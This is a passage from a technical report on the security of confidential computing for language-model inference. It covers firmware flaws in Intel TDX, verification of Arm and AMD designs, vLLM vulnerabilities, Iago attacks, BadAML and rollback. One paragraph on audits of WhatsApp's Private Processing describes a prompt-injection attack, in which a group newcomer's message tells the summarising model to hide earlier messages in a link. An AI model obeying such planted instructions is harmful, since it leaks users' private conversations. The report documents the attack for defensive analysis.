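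The host could carry out the attack on a single server by exporting and importing there. The module checked the setting that permits migration when it exported a CVM but not when it imported one, so the attacker could change the setting in between. The attacker could therefore imitate even the CVM of a model company that had never permitted migration.

Intel changed the module so that, after a migration, the attestation report always identifies the helper on the destination server. A malicious helper now appears in the report, and an honest one rejects a malicious partner. The module also checks the migration setting on import. The joint review gives this flaw a severity score of only 6.0 (medium), although the flaw let an attacker pass off any program as any other. An operator that installs updates in order of severity could easily have postponed this one.

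### From migratable to debuggable

The flaw that Google found in 2025 and published in February 2026 is a timing error. A CVM can have a debug setting that gives the host access to its memory and registers. Developers need this setting for testing, and the attestation report shows when it is on. The TDX module rejects the import of a CVM with debugging enabled, because migration is meant for CVMs that hold real secrets.

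Swidowski and colleagues got around this refusal. Imports take a long time, so the module sometimes pauses them to let the host do other work. During the pause, the module did not mark the CVM as half imported, so the host could call the function that sets up a new CVM, for which debugging is allowed. Even if that call failed, it left the debug setting switched on. The import then resumed without checking the setting again, which is a time-of-check to time-of-use error.

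The host could then read the key that protected the migration and decrypt everything in the CVM. For the hospital, that would include any notes in memory and the key to the model's weights. The attestation check before the move would have passed, because the CVM was still sound then. The reviewers wrote a working exploit. They point out that an attacker could also start a migration on a single server, never finish it and keep reading memory as the CVM ran.

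Intel fixed this flaw, which has a severity score of 7.9, by adding a state that blocks the ordinary set-up function once an import has begun. It delivered fixes for the five vulnerabilities between September and December 2025 but withheld the details until February 2026, because each cloud provider needed months to test and install updates to such privileged firmware. During those months, customers who had not heard of the flaw had no reason to demand the fixed version. Google reports that it has never enabled live migration for its production CVMs, and customers can confirm this from their attestation reports.

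### The cost of added features

Many of the known flaws involve live migration. Four of the six vulnerabilities in the 2024 review were in live migration, and three of the five in the 2026 review were in functions that exist only to support it. Both teams concentrated on new features, so these shares partly reflect where they looked. The 2024 team had studied migration closely before Google found flaws there, so either the 2024 team missed those flaws or later changes introduced them.

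The model company can and should refuse to let its own CVM migrate, which would have blocked the debug attack. But this would not have stopped an impostor from forging the company's measurements, or a host from building its own migratable CVM and using it to attack the module, which every CVM on the server shares.

Swidowski and colleagues therefore want switches that turn a feature off for the whole server. The host would set them at startup, they would stay fixed until the next restart, and the attestation report would include their settings. Intel would also have to reorganise the code so that nothing could reach the disabled parts. The module sometimes gains a feature before the other software that feature needs is ready, which exposes customers to extra risk without any benefit.

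Intel has removed a feature that let a host reconnect a helper to a CVM by its identifier alone. The 2024 review had shown that an attacker could change a helper's identifier through migration, and so attach a malicious helper to a CVM that had already passed attestation. Intel said it would reconsider the removal if anyone needed the feature. Removing a feature is probably the easiest kind of repair, but it works only when customers do not yet depend on that feature.

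### What software tools added to the reviews

Three of the five vulnerabilities in the 2026 review come from speculative execution, in which a processor predicts the outcome of a check and continues working before the check finishes. If the prediction was wrong, the processor discards the work, but traces remain in its cache, and an attacker who measures the cache can learn something about the data.

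The reviewers used Google's Gemini models to search 97 of the module's functions for code that leaks in this way. The search took about five hours and produced about 200 reports, many of them duplicates. People then spent three days sorting the reports and narrowed them to 16 distinct cases. Intel had already fixed nine, which at least showed that the models could recognise the pattern, and two were not exploitable on existing hardware. The remaining five were new, and Intel assigned them to three vulnerabilities.

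Gemini was less helpful with memory errors. It sometimes overlooked a check on the line just before the access it flagged, and its false reports were plausible enough to take a long time to refute. These results are for models from 2025, and much stronger ones have appeared since. The reviewers also tried Frama-C, a tool that analyses C programs with formal methods, but all of its memory-safety warnings were false. They recommend rewriting the module in a memory-safe language such as Rust, which would have prevented some of the flaws they found.

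A review can also rule out a particular attack. Swidowski and colleagues asked whether a host could export the same page of memory twice under the same key and counter value, and tell from the two ciphertexts whether the page had changed. The module increases the 64-bit counter with every export, so an attacker would have to wait for it to run through all its values, which the reviewers estimated would take about 2,285 years. Anyone can continue this kind of work without a TDX server because Microsoft has published Cornelius, the emulator from the 2024 review.

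### Proof and model checking for Arm

Arm's firmware has had more formal verification. In *Design and Verification of the Arm Confidential Compute Architecture*, Li, Li and colleagues (2022) proved the security and correctness of the firmware that manages CVMs on Arm processors. Most of them worked at Columbia University and the others at Arm. In this design, the untrusted host decides how much memory each CVM gets but cannot read its contents, even if the host runs at a higher privilege level than the CVM.

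The proof covers conditions that are especially hard to test. Several processor cores can run the firmware at once and change the same page tables, which record where each piece of memory belongs. On Arm hardware, one core may also see another's writes out of program order. A bug may appear only when two cores act with a particular timing, and a test could run for months without producing it. The firmware also mixes C and assembly code, so the proof has to follow calls between them. Li and colleagues describe this as the first proof for software with these features.

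However, the proof dates from 2022 and covers only the code verified then. The RMM has changed since, and each change can invalidate part of the proof, which someone then has to repair.

For day-to-day development, Arm uses a more automatic method, which it published in 2023. *Verifying components of Arm® Confidential Computing Architecture with ESBMC* (Wu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works. For each RMM command, Arm's specification gives the conditions before the command runs and the required result. For example, the command that transfers a block of memory to the protected world must return an error if the address is misaligned or the block is already in use there. If the command succeeds, the block must be marked as delegated.

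A generator turns these rules into a small program that calls the command with arbitrary inputs from an arbitrary starting state and compares the result with the specification. CBMC, a bounded model checker for C, then searches for cases where the two differ. Arm's engineers have confirmed and fixed several such cases, and they were gradually adding the checks to the automatic tests that run when the code changes.

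Wu and colleagues rechecked eight commands with another model checker, ESBMC. The two tools' results matched on five commands, two of which both found safe. On the other three, ESBMC reported 23 violations that CBMC had missed. The sharpest difference was on the command that activates a CVM, which CBMC had passed as safe but in which ESBMC found three violations.

The 23 broken assertions may come from fewer than 23 bugs, since a single mistake can break many assertions. Wu and colleagues had confirmed only one finding when they published. In that case, the RMM converted a memory address to a number in a way that the C language leaves undefined, and Arm already had a fix awaiting review. Checking the others was slow because each report can run to thousands of steps.

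The confirmed case also exposed an error in CBMC. One of its developers acknowledged that the tool modelled memory incorrectly, so a "safe" result had meant only that a faulty tool found no problem. Using two independent checkers reduces this risk. The added checking does not cover timing problems between cores, because the study left data races to future work. The 2022 proof is still the better evidence for those.

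The TF-RMM firmware has a proof but still lacked fuzz tests in April 2026, according to its contributors' threat model. Arm would learn something from doing both, because a fuzzer runs the finished program, including whatever the compiler and outside libraries have added, and a proof about the source code may leave these additions out.

### A model of AMD SEV

The formal work on AMD's technology checks the published design, not the firmware's code. In *Formal Verification of Secure Encrypted Virtualization*, Weerasena, Das and Mishra (2026) built a model of about 1,360 lines from AMD's specifications. Das works at AMD, and the other two are at the University of Florida. The model includes the page-ownership table, the encryption keys and the steps for starting, running, migrating and ending a guest.

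They define confidentiality by comparing two runs, σ₁ and σ₂, in which the guests compute different things in private. Both guests receive the same inputs, and whatever the attacker may legitimately observe is also the same. Let A(σ[i]) be the attacker's state after step i. If the attacker starts from the same state in both runs, then confidentiality requires that

A(σ₁[i]) = A(σ₂[i]) for every step i.

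The general definition of confidentiality requires that a guest's secret make no difference that an attacker can detect. Fourteen narrower properties were derived from this definition. For example, nobody may decrypt one guest's memory with another guest's key, and a guest may receive secrets only after attestation. A solver searched for counterexamples and found none for these 14 properties or for seven others about integrity. Checking specific properties is easier than proving that the general definition holds, but it can miss a leak that none of them describes.

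They also tested availability, and the results match AMD's own position: the property for the host held and the one for the guest failed.

The choice of properties deserves as much scrutiny as the result, because the solver can confirm that a model has a property, but people must decide whether it is the right one. For example, one of the seven integrity properties requires that secrets given to a guest at launch disappear when it migrates. This would be inconvenient for the hospital's service, since the server needs its keys to keep running after the move.

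The assumptions are a bigger limitation. Weerasena and colleagues assume that "a trusted cloud provider" has already set up the platform correctly, and they do not model that step. But the hospital wants protection from that provider. They also assume that the page-ownership table is hardware that works as specified. The RMPocalypse attack on this table breaks that assumption, so the 21 successful checks do not rule out the attack.

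Formal work on TDX has a similar scope. Weerasena and colleagues cite one project that models its attestation and another that checks the life cycle of a CVM. Either could reveal a design mistake, but the debug flaw came from how the code handled a pause and a failed call, so a model would have caught the flaw only if it included both events.

### What every proof leaves to the hardware

A proof about firmware assumes that the processor behaves as described. Li and colleagues rely on the hardware to create and enforce the separate memory space for CVMs, and their firmware controls that hardware. If a design error in the processor let the host into this space, the proof would still be valid, but the notes would be exposed. A flaw in the encryption engine or microcode, or a leak of the keys, could have the same effect. EntrySign, for example, was a flaw that made AMD's processors accept forged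 microcode.

A model with no cache or clock also cannot represent timing leaks. The AMD model omits low-level processor behaviour to keep the analysis manageable, so it could not have revealed leaks like the three caused by speculative execution in the TDX module. The attacker in such a model can send commands but has no physical access to the memory chips.

None of these reviews and proofs covered the firmware of the GPU that processes the hospital's notes. The most thorough proof is for Arm's firmware, but the configurations that NVIDIA lists for confidential containers use Intel and AMD processors. On an Intel server, the hospital depends mainly on reviewers finding the serious flaws in the TDX module before an attacker does, and on the operator installing the fixes.

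## Bugs in the code that runs inside the protected environment

Bugs in the inference server can expose the hospital's notes even if the firmware is perfect. A TEE protects a program from its surroundings but not from its own bugs, so an attacker who takes over the server can read whatever it reads. Anyone who can send the server a request, or get a document into one, can attempt this without access to the host.

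A memory-safety bug lets a program read or write memory it should not access. In a buffer overflow, the program writes past the end of the memory it reserved. In a use-after-free, it keeps using memory it has already released. An attacker who controls what ends up in that memory can often make the program run code of their choice. In a logic bug, the program uses memory correctly but does the wrong thing because its developers wrote the wrong instructions.

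Suppose the hospital's service accepts scanned referral letters. An outside attacker could send a letter with a malformed image that overflows a buffer in the image decoder, and might then control a program that holds other patients' notes. Logic bugs could expose the notes even if nobody takes control of the program. The server might write prompts to a log that leaves the CVM, or fail to check whether a doctor may see a patient's record. A debug mode left on by mistake could return internal data in error messages, and a mix-up in the KV cache could put one patient's details into another's summary.

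### Memory errors in enclaves

Researchers demonstrated the danger on SGX first. *Guardian* (2021), a study of enclave bugs, credits Dark-ROP with the first memory-corruption attack on an enclave. The attack exploits an existing memory error and strings together short pieces of the enclave's own code, so the attacker doesn't need to inject any. One memory error could therefore let the attacker extract keys that the enclave had derived and generate attestation reports with contents the attacker chose. A successor attack, described in *The Guard's Dilemma*, needed no kernel privileges and worked even on enclaves that randomise their memory layout to make such attacks harder.

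This early work assumed that a bug existed. *TeeRex* (2020) presents a tool that searches enclaves for exploitable memory errors, and concludes that programmers introduce them easily. Programmers often moved existing software into an enclave without revising it for a hostile operating system, which preserved old bugs and added new ones. CVMs remove the need to split a program in two, but software moved into one unchanged also keeps its existing bugs.

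### Flaws in an inference server

A flaw in vLLM, a widely used open-source inference server, combined a logic bug with a memory error. According to *CVE-2026-22778* in the US National Vulnerability Database, vLLM responded to an invalid image with an error message that revealed a memory address. Operating systems place programs at random addresses so that attackers can't predict them, and this leak cut the number of possible guesses from 4 billion to about 8. The attacker could then use an overflow in a JPEG 2000 image decoder to run code on the server. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-22778* rates the flaw as critical and traces the overflow to a separate vulnerability in software that vLLM relies on. The flaw was present from version 0.8.3 until version 0.14.1 fixed it.

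A TEE would not have stopped this attack. The image arrives in an ordinary encrypted request, the server decrypts it inside the CVM, and the attacker's code then runs where the notes and weights are. The attestation report would not change, because it covers what the CVM loaded at startup. Attestation could still have shortened the exposure, because a hospital that knew which hash belonged to which version could have refused to send notes to an unpatched server. With an ordinary server, the hospital would have had to trust the operator's claim that the update was in place.

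OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2018*, an entry in an open database of software vulnerabilities, describes a more direct attack on vLLM versions 0.10.2 and 0.11.0. These versions unsafely rebuilt program objects from untrusted data, so anyone with access to the interface could crash the server and potentially run code on it. An attacker with one doctor's stolen password might have been able to do this, whether or not the server ran in a TEE.

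Three other flaws let code bundled with a model run. Models on the public repository Hugging Face can include Python files, and vLLM has a setting that lets users refuse to run them. Before version 0.14.0, vLLM ran some of these files at startup without checking the setting. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-22807* gives this flaw a severity score of 8.8 out of 10. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-4944* reports that vLLM's code for two model families, NemotronVL and KimiK25, always granted permission, whatever the user had chosen. The third flaw was a security check written as an assertion, which Python skips in optimised mode. Version 0.22.0 fixed this flaw, which NVD's *CVE-2026-41523* (2026) made public in June.

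A TEE can block malicious models from outsiders if the attested image accepts only models that the model company has signed. But these flaws are a serious problem for a hospital that distrusts the model company. The open loader that Pattern Labs and Anthropic propose works only if the model contains only data. If the loader had a flaw like these, a secret model could carry secret code, and the hospital could not find that code by reading the loader.

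### Two audits of WhatsApp's service

WhatsApp's Private Processing resembles the hospital's service. It summarises private messages with a language model that runs in CVMs on AMD processors and NVIDIA H100 GPUs. In *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025), Meta promises that no one, including Meta and WhatsApp, can access the messages.

Two security firms tested that promise in 2025. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) describes Trail of Bits' review, which took 12 engineer-weeks. *Security and Privacy Assessment* (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of NCC Group's review, which took 115 person-days.

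| Findings | Hess and colleagues | Bakos Lang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| High severity | 8 | 0 |
| Medium | 4 | 3 |
| Low | 4 | 14 |
| Informational | 12 | 4 |
| Total | 28 | 21 |
| Fully fixed | 16 | 16 |
| Partly fixed | 4 | 0 |
| Open or accepted as a risk | 8 | 5 |

Severity ratings can differ widely between reviewers. Both teams found that WhatsApp's app accepted a server's own report of its firmware version without checking it against AMD's certificate. Hess and colleagues rated this flaw high, while Bakos Lang and colleagues rated it low.

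Of the eight high-severity findings, six concern attestation or the public record of approved software, and two concern data that the host feeds into the CVM. None is a memory error in the inference server. Trail of Bits concluded in a later summary, *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), that the problems lay in implementation and deployment, not in the TEE model.

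However, the audits are weak evidence about the inference server because neither team examined all of its code. Hess and colleagues did not comprehensively analyse the open-source software that ran the Llama model, and Bakos Lang and colleagues excluded third-party dependencies. The NCC Group team did check how Meta had compiled its inference libraries and found that most lacked standard defences such as stack canaries, which are values placed in memory so that a program can detect an overflow before using corrupted data.

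Meta responded by switching to an off-the-shelf copy of vLLM and accepting the remaining risk. Bakos Lang and colleagues saw an advantage in the bug tracking and maintenance that popular software receives. But such software also has serious bugs, like the flaws described above, and attackers can read the same public reports as defenders. The WhatsApp service sent its model only text, so an attacker could not have used the image flaw through the app's normal interface.

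The auditors also found logic bugs in Meta's own code. The CVM exports some log lines for debugging, and a filter is supposed to block any that contain sensitive data. Meta's design required the filter to drop every line containing non-ASCII characters, which could indicate sensitive data, but the code did not. Meta fixed this after Bakos Lang and colleagues reported it. Hess and colleagues found that a switch meant to disable the model returned an error message and then sent the user's query to the model anyway.

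Another finding, by Bakos Lang and colleagues, was an attack that required no programming error in the usual sense. Someone who joins a WhatsApp group late cannot read its earlier messages, but the model can summarize those messages together with the newcomer's. The newcomer could write a message instructing the model to add a link with parts of the earlier conversation hidden in its address. Anyone who clicked the link would send those parts to the newcomer's server. Meta stopped making links in summaries clickable. A referral letter containing instructions for the model could create the same risk at the hospital, and memory encryption would not help because the model is supposed to read the letter.

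### When the operator cannot see inside

A TEE can make a break-in harder to detect. On an ordinary server, the operator can scan a virtual machine's memory for malicious code or attach a debugger to it. NVIDIA says its architecture blocks standard debugging and administrative tools from accessing the protected workload. Filters outside the CVM also can't check incoming requests for attacks, because the requests are still encrypted there, so they would miss the malformed scan.

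Investigating afterwards is also harder. WhatsApp's service is designed to keep no user data once it has answered a request, which protects privacy but leaves less evidence. Google allows no shell access on the TPU platform (its own AI chips) behind a similar service, Private AI Compute, according to The Hacker News' *Google Launches Private AI Compute* (2025), so engineers cannot log in to inspect it directly.

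Attestation does not solve this problem. Hess and colleagues reviewed a plan to run WhatsApp's applications in containers inside the CVM, with a trusted agent reporting each container's measurement. They warned that a malicious application that escaped its container could hide the breach by generating reports with false measurements.

The operator can still see where traffic goes and how much there is, so a server that suddenly sends gigabytes to an unknown address would stand out. The model company can also put monitoring tools inside the attested image, but those tools add code to the TCB, and WhatsApp's log filter shows that exporting their results creates another way for data to leak. The company should run the tools itself to keep the operator out of the TCB.

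Preventing the operator from seeing inside the guest is also part of the protection, because an operator that can scan the guest's memory for malware can also read the notes there, and so can an intruder who takes over the scanner. Despite its many reservations, ANSSI considers confidential computing a significant extra layer of defence. For the hospital, giving up the operator's monitoring is probably worthwhile if the model company monitors its own software competently. But a small company that had relied on its cloud provider to spot intruders could end up less safe.

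### Which remedies help

Memory-safe languages prevent most overflows and use-after-free bugs, but they do little about logic bugs. Meta's engineers wrote the faulty log filter in Rust, whose strings allow non-ASCII characters by default. A different language would not have fixed the three model-loading flaws in vLLM either. Rewriting vLLM in Rust would also not have removed the overflow in the image decoder, because the decoder came from another project.

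Removing unused features takes less work and helps against both kinds of bug. If the hospital summarises only typed notes, the model company can leave out image input, which would have blocked the attack through the JPEG 2000 decoder. Meta removed unnecessary dependencies from its copy of vLLM for similar reasons. The code that reads prompts and runs the model has to stay, because every request uses it.

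Privilege separation limits what an attacker gains from taking over one component. Bakos Lang and colleagues found that WhatsApp's main service ran as root, the account with full control of the system, and Meta responded by putting the service in a container. Hess and colleagues warn that attackers can sometimes escape containers, and that an attacker who controls the application can still tamper with its answers to other users. A container also cannot hide the notes from the inference server.

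A layer isolated from both the host and the guest can help protect secrets such as the private key that a confidential virtual machine (CVM) uses to prove its identity to users. Meta stores this key inside the CVM, where an attacker who broke in could copy it and impersonate the service. Bakos Lang and colleagues recommended handling the key in an isolated layer instead. Meta accepted the risk because each key is short-lived, but said it would explore ways to isolate the key further.

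Limits on outgoing traffic can stop an attacker who breaks in from sending data out. Hess and colleagues recommend that containers never start outgoing connections and respond only to requests from approved internal sources. Such limits need testing. WhatsApp's CVMs were supposed to communicate through a single controlled channel, but Bakos Lang and colleagues found that they also activated any network card the hypervisor offered, which could have carried data out. Meta blocked these cards. NCC Group's (2025) review of Google's Private AI Compute included the access lists for outgoing data.

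These limits work best against someone like the sender of the malicious referral letter, who never sees the server's answers and needs another way to collect the notes. They do much less against a logged-in user, who could receive stolen notes in the reply to an ordinary request, just as vLLM's error message revealed a memory address. If the model company serves several hospitals, each should therefore have its own CVM, so that a malicious user at one hospital cannot reach another's notes through a bug in a shared server.

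## False answers from an untrusted operating system or hypervisor

An outsider can attack the inference server only through the data it accepts, such as a malformed scan. The host can also attack it by returning false answers, because the server's software constantly requests memory, files, network data and the time from the layer beneath it and acts on what it receives.

In an Iago attack, an untrusted host returns false answers that lead trusted code to harm itself. Checkoway and Shacham (2013) named the attack in *Iago Attacks*, after the character in Shakespeare's *Othello* who ruins his commander with false information. They studied systems such as Overshadow, which hid a program's memory from the operating system's kernel but still let the kernel answer the program's system calls, which are its requests for memory, files and other resources.

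Ordinary programs rarely check the kernel's answers thoroughly. On a normal computer, the kernel can already read and change a program's memory, so checking would add no security against a hostile kernel. A TEE removes this direct access, but existing software still relies on the kernel to behave as documented.

### A false address in a correct program

Suppose a program requests a new block of memory from the kernel, receives an address and reads data into memory at that address. The program also has a stack, which holds local values and the return addresses that record where to continue when a function ends. If the kernel supplies an address inside the stack, the program overwrites its own return address with data from the kernel. When the function ends, the program continues at a location set by the kernel. Memory encryption does not prevent this, because the program itself writes the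 data.

Most programs request memory through malloc, a standard C function that stores the size of each block beside the block. Checkoway and Shacham's kernel gave malloc false answers about where the available memory began and ended, which made malloc overwrite a return address with a number the kernel had chosen. This was enough to take over a program that only requested 100 bytes. In another test, a server program from the encryption library OpenSSL printed its own private key. Checkoway and Shacham ran these tests on ordinary Linux with address randomisation switched off, and they did not claim to have broken Overshadow itself.

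A false answer can also do harm without corrupting memory. The web server Apache started several processes with identical random state and relied on each one's process ID and the current time to make their later random values differ. If the kernel gave two processes the same ID and time, both would produce the same values, and the second would accept a recording of the first one's encrypted session. Replaying a session that contained a PayPal transfer could then repeat the transfer. A programmer checking which of the kernel's answers are critical to security could easily overlook the process ID.

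### Which answers a program can check

*Emilia* (Cui, Zhao and Lie, 2021) measured how common these weaknesses are. Its tool replaces the kernel's answers with invented ones and records which make a program corrupt its memory. It found 51 flaws in 17 applications and the C library glibc. Only one application, WolfSSH, had none. The table uses the paper's classification.

| Type of answer | Example | Flaws | What a check needs |
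|---|---|---|---|
| Static | An impossible error code | 1 | A fixed list of valid values |
| Local | A length greater than the buffer | 41 | The program's own request |
| Stateful | A label the program attached to a connection earlier | 6 | A record of earlier requests |
| Unauthenticated channel | A message between two parts of one program | 1 | Cryptographic authentication |
| External | The size of a file | 2 | Information from outside the program |

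Simple comparisons would stop the 42 static and local flaws, which make up 82.4 percent of the total. For example, OpenSSH asks the kernel to write a file path into a buffer and report the path's length, then writes a zero at the end of the path. If the reported length is too large, OpenSSH writes the zero outside the buffer. Comparing the length with the size of the buffer prevents this.

The 82.4 percent overstates how much of the whole problem such checks solve, because Cui and colleagues counted only memory corruption. A false date seldom corrupts memory, so their tool would usually have missed the harm it causes.

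Address ranges are harder to check than lengths. A checker can list the blocks already in use and reject a new one that overlaps them. Cui and colleagues report that almost all the protection layers they surveyed do this. But Checkoway and Shacham point out that some programs overlap memory deliberately, so a strict rule could break those programs. They leave open whether a checker can always validate an answer with a fixed amount of stored information, or whether its records must grow as the program runs.

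A CVM can't fully check other answers locally. For example, it can't work out today's date from its own memory. If the host set the hospital server's clock back a year, the server might accept an expired certificate whose private key someone had since stolen. The server can ask a trusted time service over an authenticated connection and include a nonce to rule out an old reply. The host can still delay the reply, so the server learns only that the true time is no earlier than the stated one.

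A program also can't tell from the kernel's answer whether a message has left the machine. The program needs a signed acknowledgement from the recipient, and if none arrives, it can't know whether the host dropped the message or the acknowledgement. It also can't tell from the kernel's answer whether a file is current, because the host can return an old but authentic copy.

### Errors in the code that does the checking

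SGX developers usually leave these checks to a shielding runtime, software inside the enclave that handles everything passing between the application and the host. Van Bulck, Oswald and colleagues (2019), in *A Tale of Two Worlds*, read the code of eight such runtimes, including ones from Intel, Microsoft and Google. They found 35 vulnerabilities in ten classes. Some runtimes failed to reset processor settings on entry, and others accepted pointers (memory addresses passed as data) to the enclave's private memory.

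Iago flaws were one of the ten classes and appeared in five of the eight runtimes. Microsoft's Open Enclave, for example, requested the size of an attestation report from the host twice. It reserved memory based on the first value but passed the second to the application. A host that increased the second value could make a sample program leak up to 10 kilobytes of its private memory.

Repairs introduced further mistakes. Intel's runtime measured the length of an incoming string before checking that the string lay outside the enclave. Van Bulck and colleagues pointed the runtime at private memory and observed how far it read, which let them recover an encryption key after an average of 881 encryptions. Intel then changed the design so that the host supplies the length and the enclave checks the whole range first. Microsoft tried to adopt the same repair but left out the zero that marks the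 end of a string, which replaced the information leak with memory corruption because an application could read or write past the string's end.

Such mistakes are a reason to repeat the checks automatically. *Pandora* (Alder, Daniel and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool that uses symbolic execution, which follows a program's possible paths with unknown values in place of specific inputs. The tool analyses the finished binary that attestation measures, starting at the enclave's first instruction. Across 11 runtimes, it found 200 new vulnerable places in the code and confirmed 69 known ones.

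One of the new findings was a processor-setting problem that Microsoft had fixed after the 2019 study, but that a 2021 patch against a different attack brought back. In another runtime, EnclaveOS, the compiler had removed an overflow check from the finished program, so a reviewer who read only the source code would have thought the check was there.

One missing check can affect many lines, so the 200 places are not all independent mistakes. Several were in research prototypes or minimal test enclaves. The tool cannot explore every path through a large program, and its four detectors look only for unsafe registers, pointers, memory alignment and jumps. A clean result therefore does not show that a program is protected against a false date.

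The hospital's model doesn't run in an SGX enclave, but TDX relies on SGX for attestation. Alder and colleagues found 17 critical pointer flaws in the Windows version of Intel's attestation software. The flaws were in a launch enclave, which decides which other enclaves may run, and Intel fixed them in version 1.19. That enclave doesn't sign TDX reports, but the flaws show that a chip maker's own enclave code can lack basic checks.

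### What the host still supplies to a CVM

In a CVM, the guest's own kernel runs inside the TEE and answers system calls, so the host can no longer give the inference server a false address in reply to a memory request. But the guest's kernel relies on information from outside the TEE, so it is still exposed to some false answers.

Reshetova and Bilbao list the ways the host supplies that information, including device registers, shared memory, calls to the hypervisor, interrupts and the configuration data that describes PCI devices. An interrupt can be harmful even if it carries no false data, because an attacker may time it to make the kernel act at a useful moment for the attack.

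Drivers process much of this input. *VIA* (Hetzelt, Radev and colleagues, 2021) tested 22 Linux drivers for devices that a hypervisor can present to a guest. It ran each driver in an ordinary program and replaced the device's replies with random data. This exposed 50 bugs across 20 of the drivers. The paper classified 27 of them as able to leak or corrupt the guest's memory and the other 23 as mainly threats to availability.

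One serious bug was in the code that manages bounce buffers. When a device delivers data, the guest copies it from the shared bounce buffer into private memory. The device reports the data's length, and Linux copied that many bytes without checking whether they fit. A malicious host could overwrite private memory with data of its choice, even though it had no access to that memory. All of Linux's drivers for VirtIO, a common family of virtual devices, used this code.

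Another driver stored the address of one of its private data structures in memory that the host could change. Hetzelt and colleagues replaced it with the address of a forged structure and took control of the guest's kernel. They ran their attacks under SEV-ES, the predecessor of AMD's SEV-SNP, and argued that the same bugs could be exploited under SEV-SNP and TDX.

These counts describe Linux 5.10 and are not an estimate for a 2026 kernel. When the paper was published, developers had fixed or were fixing nine of the bugs. The underlying problem is likely to recur, because each new driver is written with its own assumptions about what a device may send.

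### Programs inside the firmware tables

During startup, the host also gives the guest ACPI tables, which describe the machine's hardware and power controls. These tables can contain small programs in a language called AML, and the guest's kernel runs them. *BadAML* (Takekoshi, Mori and colleagues, 2025) shows that a malicious host can use this feature to run code of its choice inside both Linux and Windows CVMs without changing the attestation result.

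In this attack, the host supplies a program that the kernel's AML interpreter runs with access to the guest's private memory, so the host doesn't need to subtly misreport a length or an address. The measured kernel can be exactly the one the model company approved, because the harmful code arrives separately in a table.

Measuring the tables can expose a change. According to Corgea's *Contrast BadAML injection allows arbitrary code execution*, a copy of an advisory for the container software Contrast, the attack affected Contrast on SEV-SNP servers, including a configuration with GPUs. Contrast on TDX was not affected, because the guest's firmware recorded the tables in a runtime measurement. An Intel processor alone does not provide this protection, which also depends on the firmware recording the tables and the verifier checking that measurement.

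Takekoshi and colleagues also object that someone has to decide which tables are acceptable. Because the tables' contents vary with the machine's memory, processors and devices, the model company would need trustworthy expected values for each configuration it permits.

A proposed sandbox lets AML programs access only unencrypted memory, which they need to control devices and which the host can already read and change. In tests on 18 configurations from Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle, the sandbox blocked the attack and legitimate AML still worked. Each memory access by an AML program took 14.7 percent longer on Linux and 75.8 percent longer on Windows, but these accesses are rare and happen mostly at startup.

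The Linux version needed 396 lines of code. Contrast adopted a similar sandbox. The researchers first presented the attack in 2024, but Contrast's advisory did not appear until March 2026. In 2026 Foing also proposed a patch for the Linux kernel, *ACPI: block AML access to confidential VM private memory*. The model company should confirm that the kernel in its image has this protection, particularly if it uses SEV-SNP.

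### The GPU driver in the hospital's server

Hetzelt and colleagues did not test a GPU driver, so their findings don't establish a bug rate for NVIDIA's driver. Once the driver and the GPU have set up their encrypted session, the host can no longer forge the GPU's results.

When the guest first detects the GPU, the session does not yet exist. The host controls the configuration data that identify the device and its memory ranges, and the driver must process some of this data before it can verify the GPU's identity. After the session is established, the host still delivers interrupts and can alter the shared buffer, so the driver must treat any length or position it reads from outside an authenticated message as untrusted.

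Fuzz testing could find such mistakes in the driver. Hetzelt and colleagues simulated PCI devices in 242 lines of code, and adding another driver for a supported device type mainly requires a configuration file. A useful test of NVIDIA's driver would take more work, because random replies would fail its cryptographic checks before reaching the later code. Hetzelt and colleagues removed some checksum comparisons from three simpler drivers for a similar reason. Outsiders could test the driver's published code, which runs in the guest's kernel, more easily than its closed user-mode code.

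The GPU driver also shares a kernel with other drivers, and the host chooses which virtual devices to attach. In one attack by Hetzelt and colleagues, the host attached a network card that failed to start, then attached a different model whose driver let the host control memory that the first card's driver had released. The hospital's server needed neither card, but it would have been vulnerable if its kernel still contained their drivers.

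### Choosing among the defences

The easiest first step is to remove drivers. The hospital's server needs only a GPU, a network connection and storage, so the model company can leave out all other drivers and refuse devices not on a short list. This removes bugs that nobody has found yet, but the image may then fail to start on another operator's servers if those servers have different virtual devices.

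The guest must still validate the values that its remaining drivers receive from the host. It should copy each value from shared memory into private memory before checking it, because the host could otherwise change the value between the check and its use. Van Bulck and colleagues found that the Graphene-SGX runtime failed to do this. Length and range checks are well suited to automatic testing. Developers should repeat these tests after each update, since a security patch reintroduced an old flaw in Open Enclave.

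A narrower interface leaves fewer answers to check. Fortanix deliberately kept the interface of its Rust-EDP runtime small, and Van Bulck and colleagues found no Iago flaw in it, although one of its pointer checks could overflow. Checkoway and Shacham likewise favoured writing software for an untrusted kernel over protecting existing programs unchanged. This would take a lot of work for the hospital's service, which depends on Linux and CUDA. The AML sandbox is a more practical compromise because it keeps the old interface but limits what that interface can reach.

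A device that proves its identity gives the guest a reason to trust data that the guest cannot check itself. This proof is essential for the GPU, because the guest would need a lot of computation to repeat a language model's calculation and check the answer. The proof doesn't make the driver's code safe. It also doesn't help with a virtual network card that the hypervisor creates in software, so the guest has to rely on its encrypted connections to protect network traffic.

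## Rollback and forking of saved state

A host can give the CVM last month's copy of a file without forging anything. The CVM encrypted that copy itself and added an authentication tag, a short code that only a holder of the key can compute. The tag still matches because neither the old contents nor the key has changed. A matching tag proves that the CVM once wrote this copy, but not that it is the latest version.

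The missing property is freshness, which means that the data are the latest version the program saved. *Memoir* (Parno, Lorch and colleagues, 2011) sets a broader requirement called state continuity, under which a protected program must resume after a crash or power failure in the state it was in before the interruption. A rollback violates this by giving the program an old but authentic copy of its state. In a message replay, by contrast, an attacker resends an old message to a program that still has its current state. In a fork, two copies of a program run from the same state, so different users see different histories.

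SEV-SNP and TDX protect memory against replay, at least by software attackers, but they don't protect disks. A running CVM can protect its own disk by keeping a record of the latest versions in memory. But *ROLLBACCINE* (Chu, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) points out that the host can erase this record by crashing the CVM before rolling back the disk. After the restart, the program cannot tell the attack from an ordinary crash.

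### A limit of 1,000 queries

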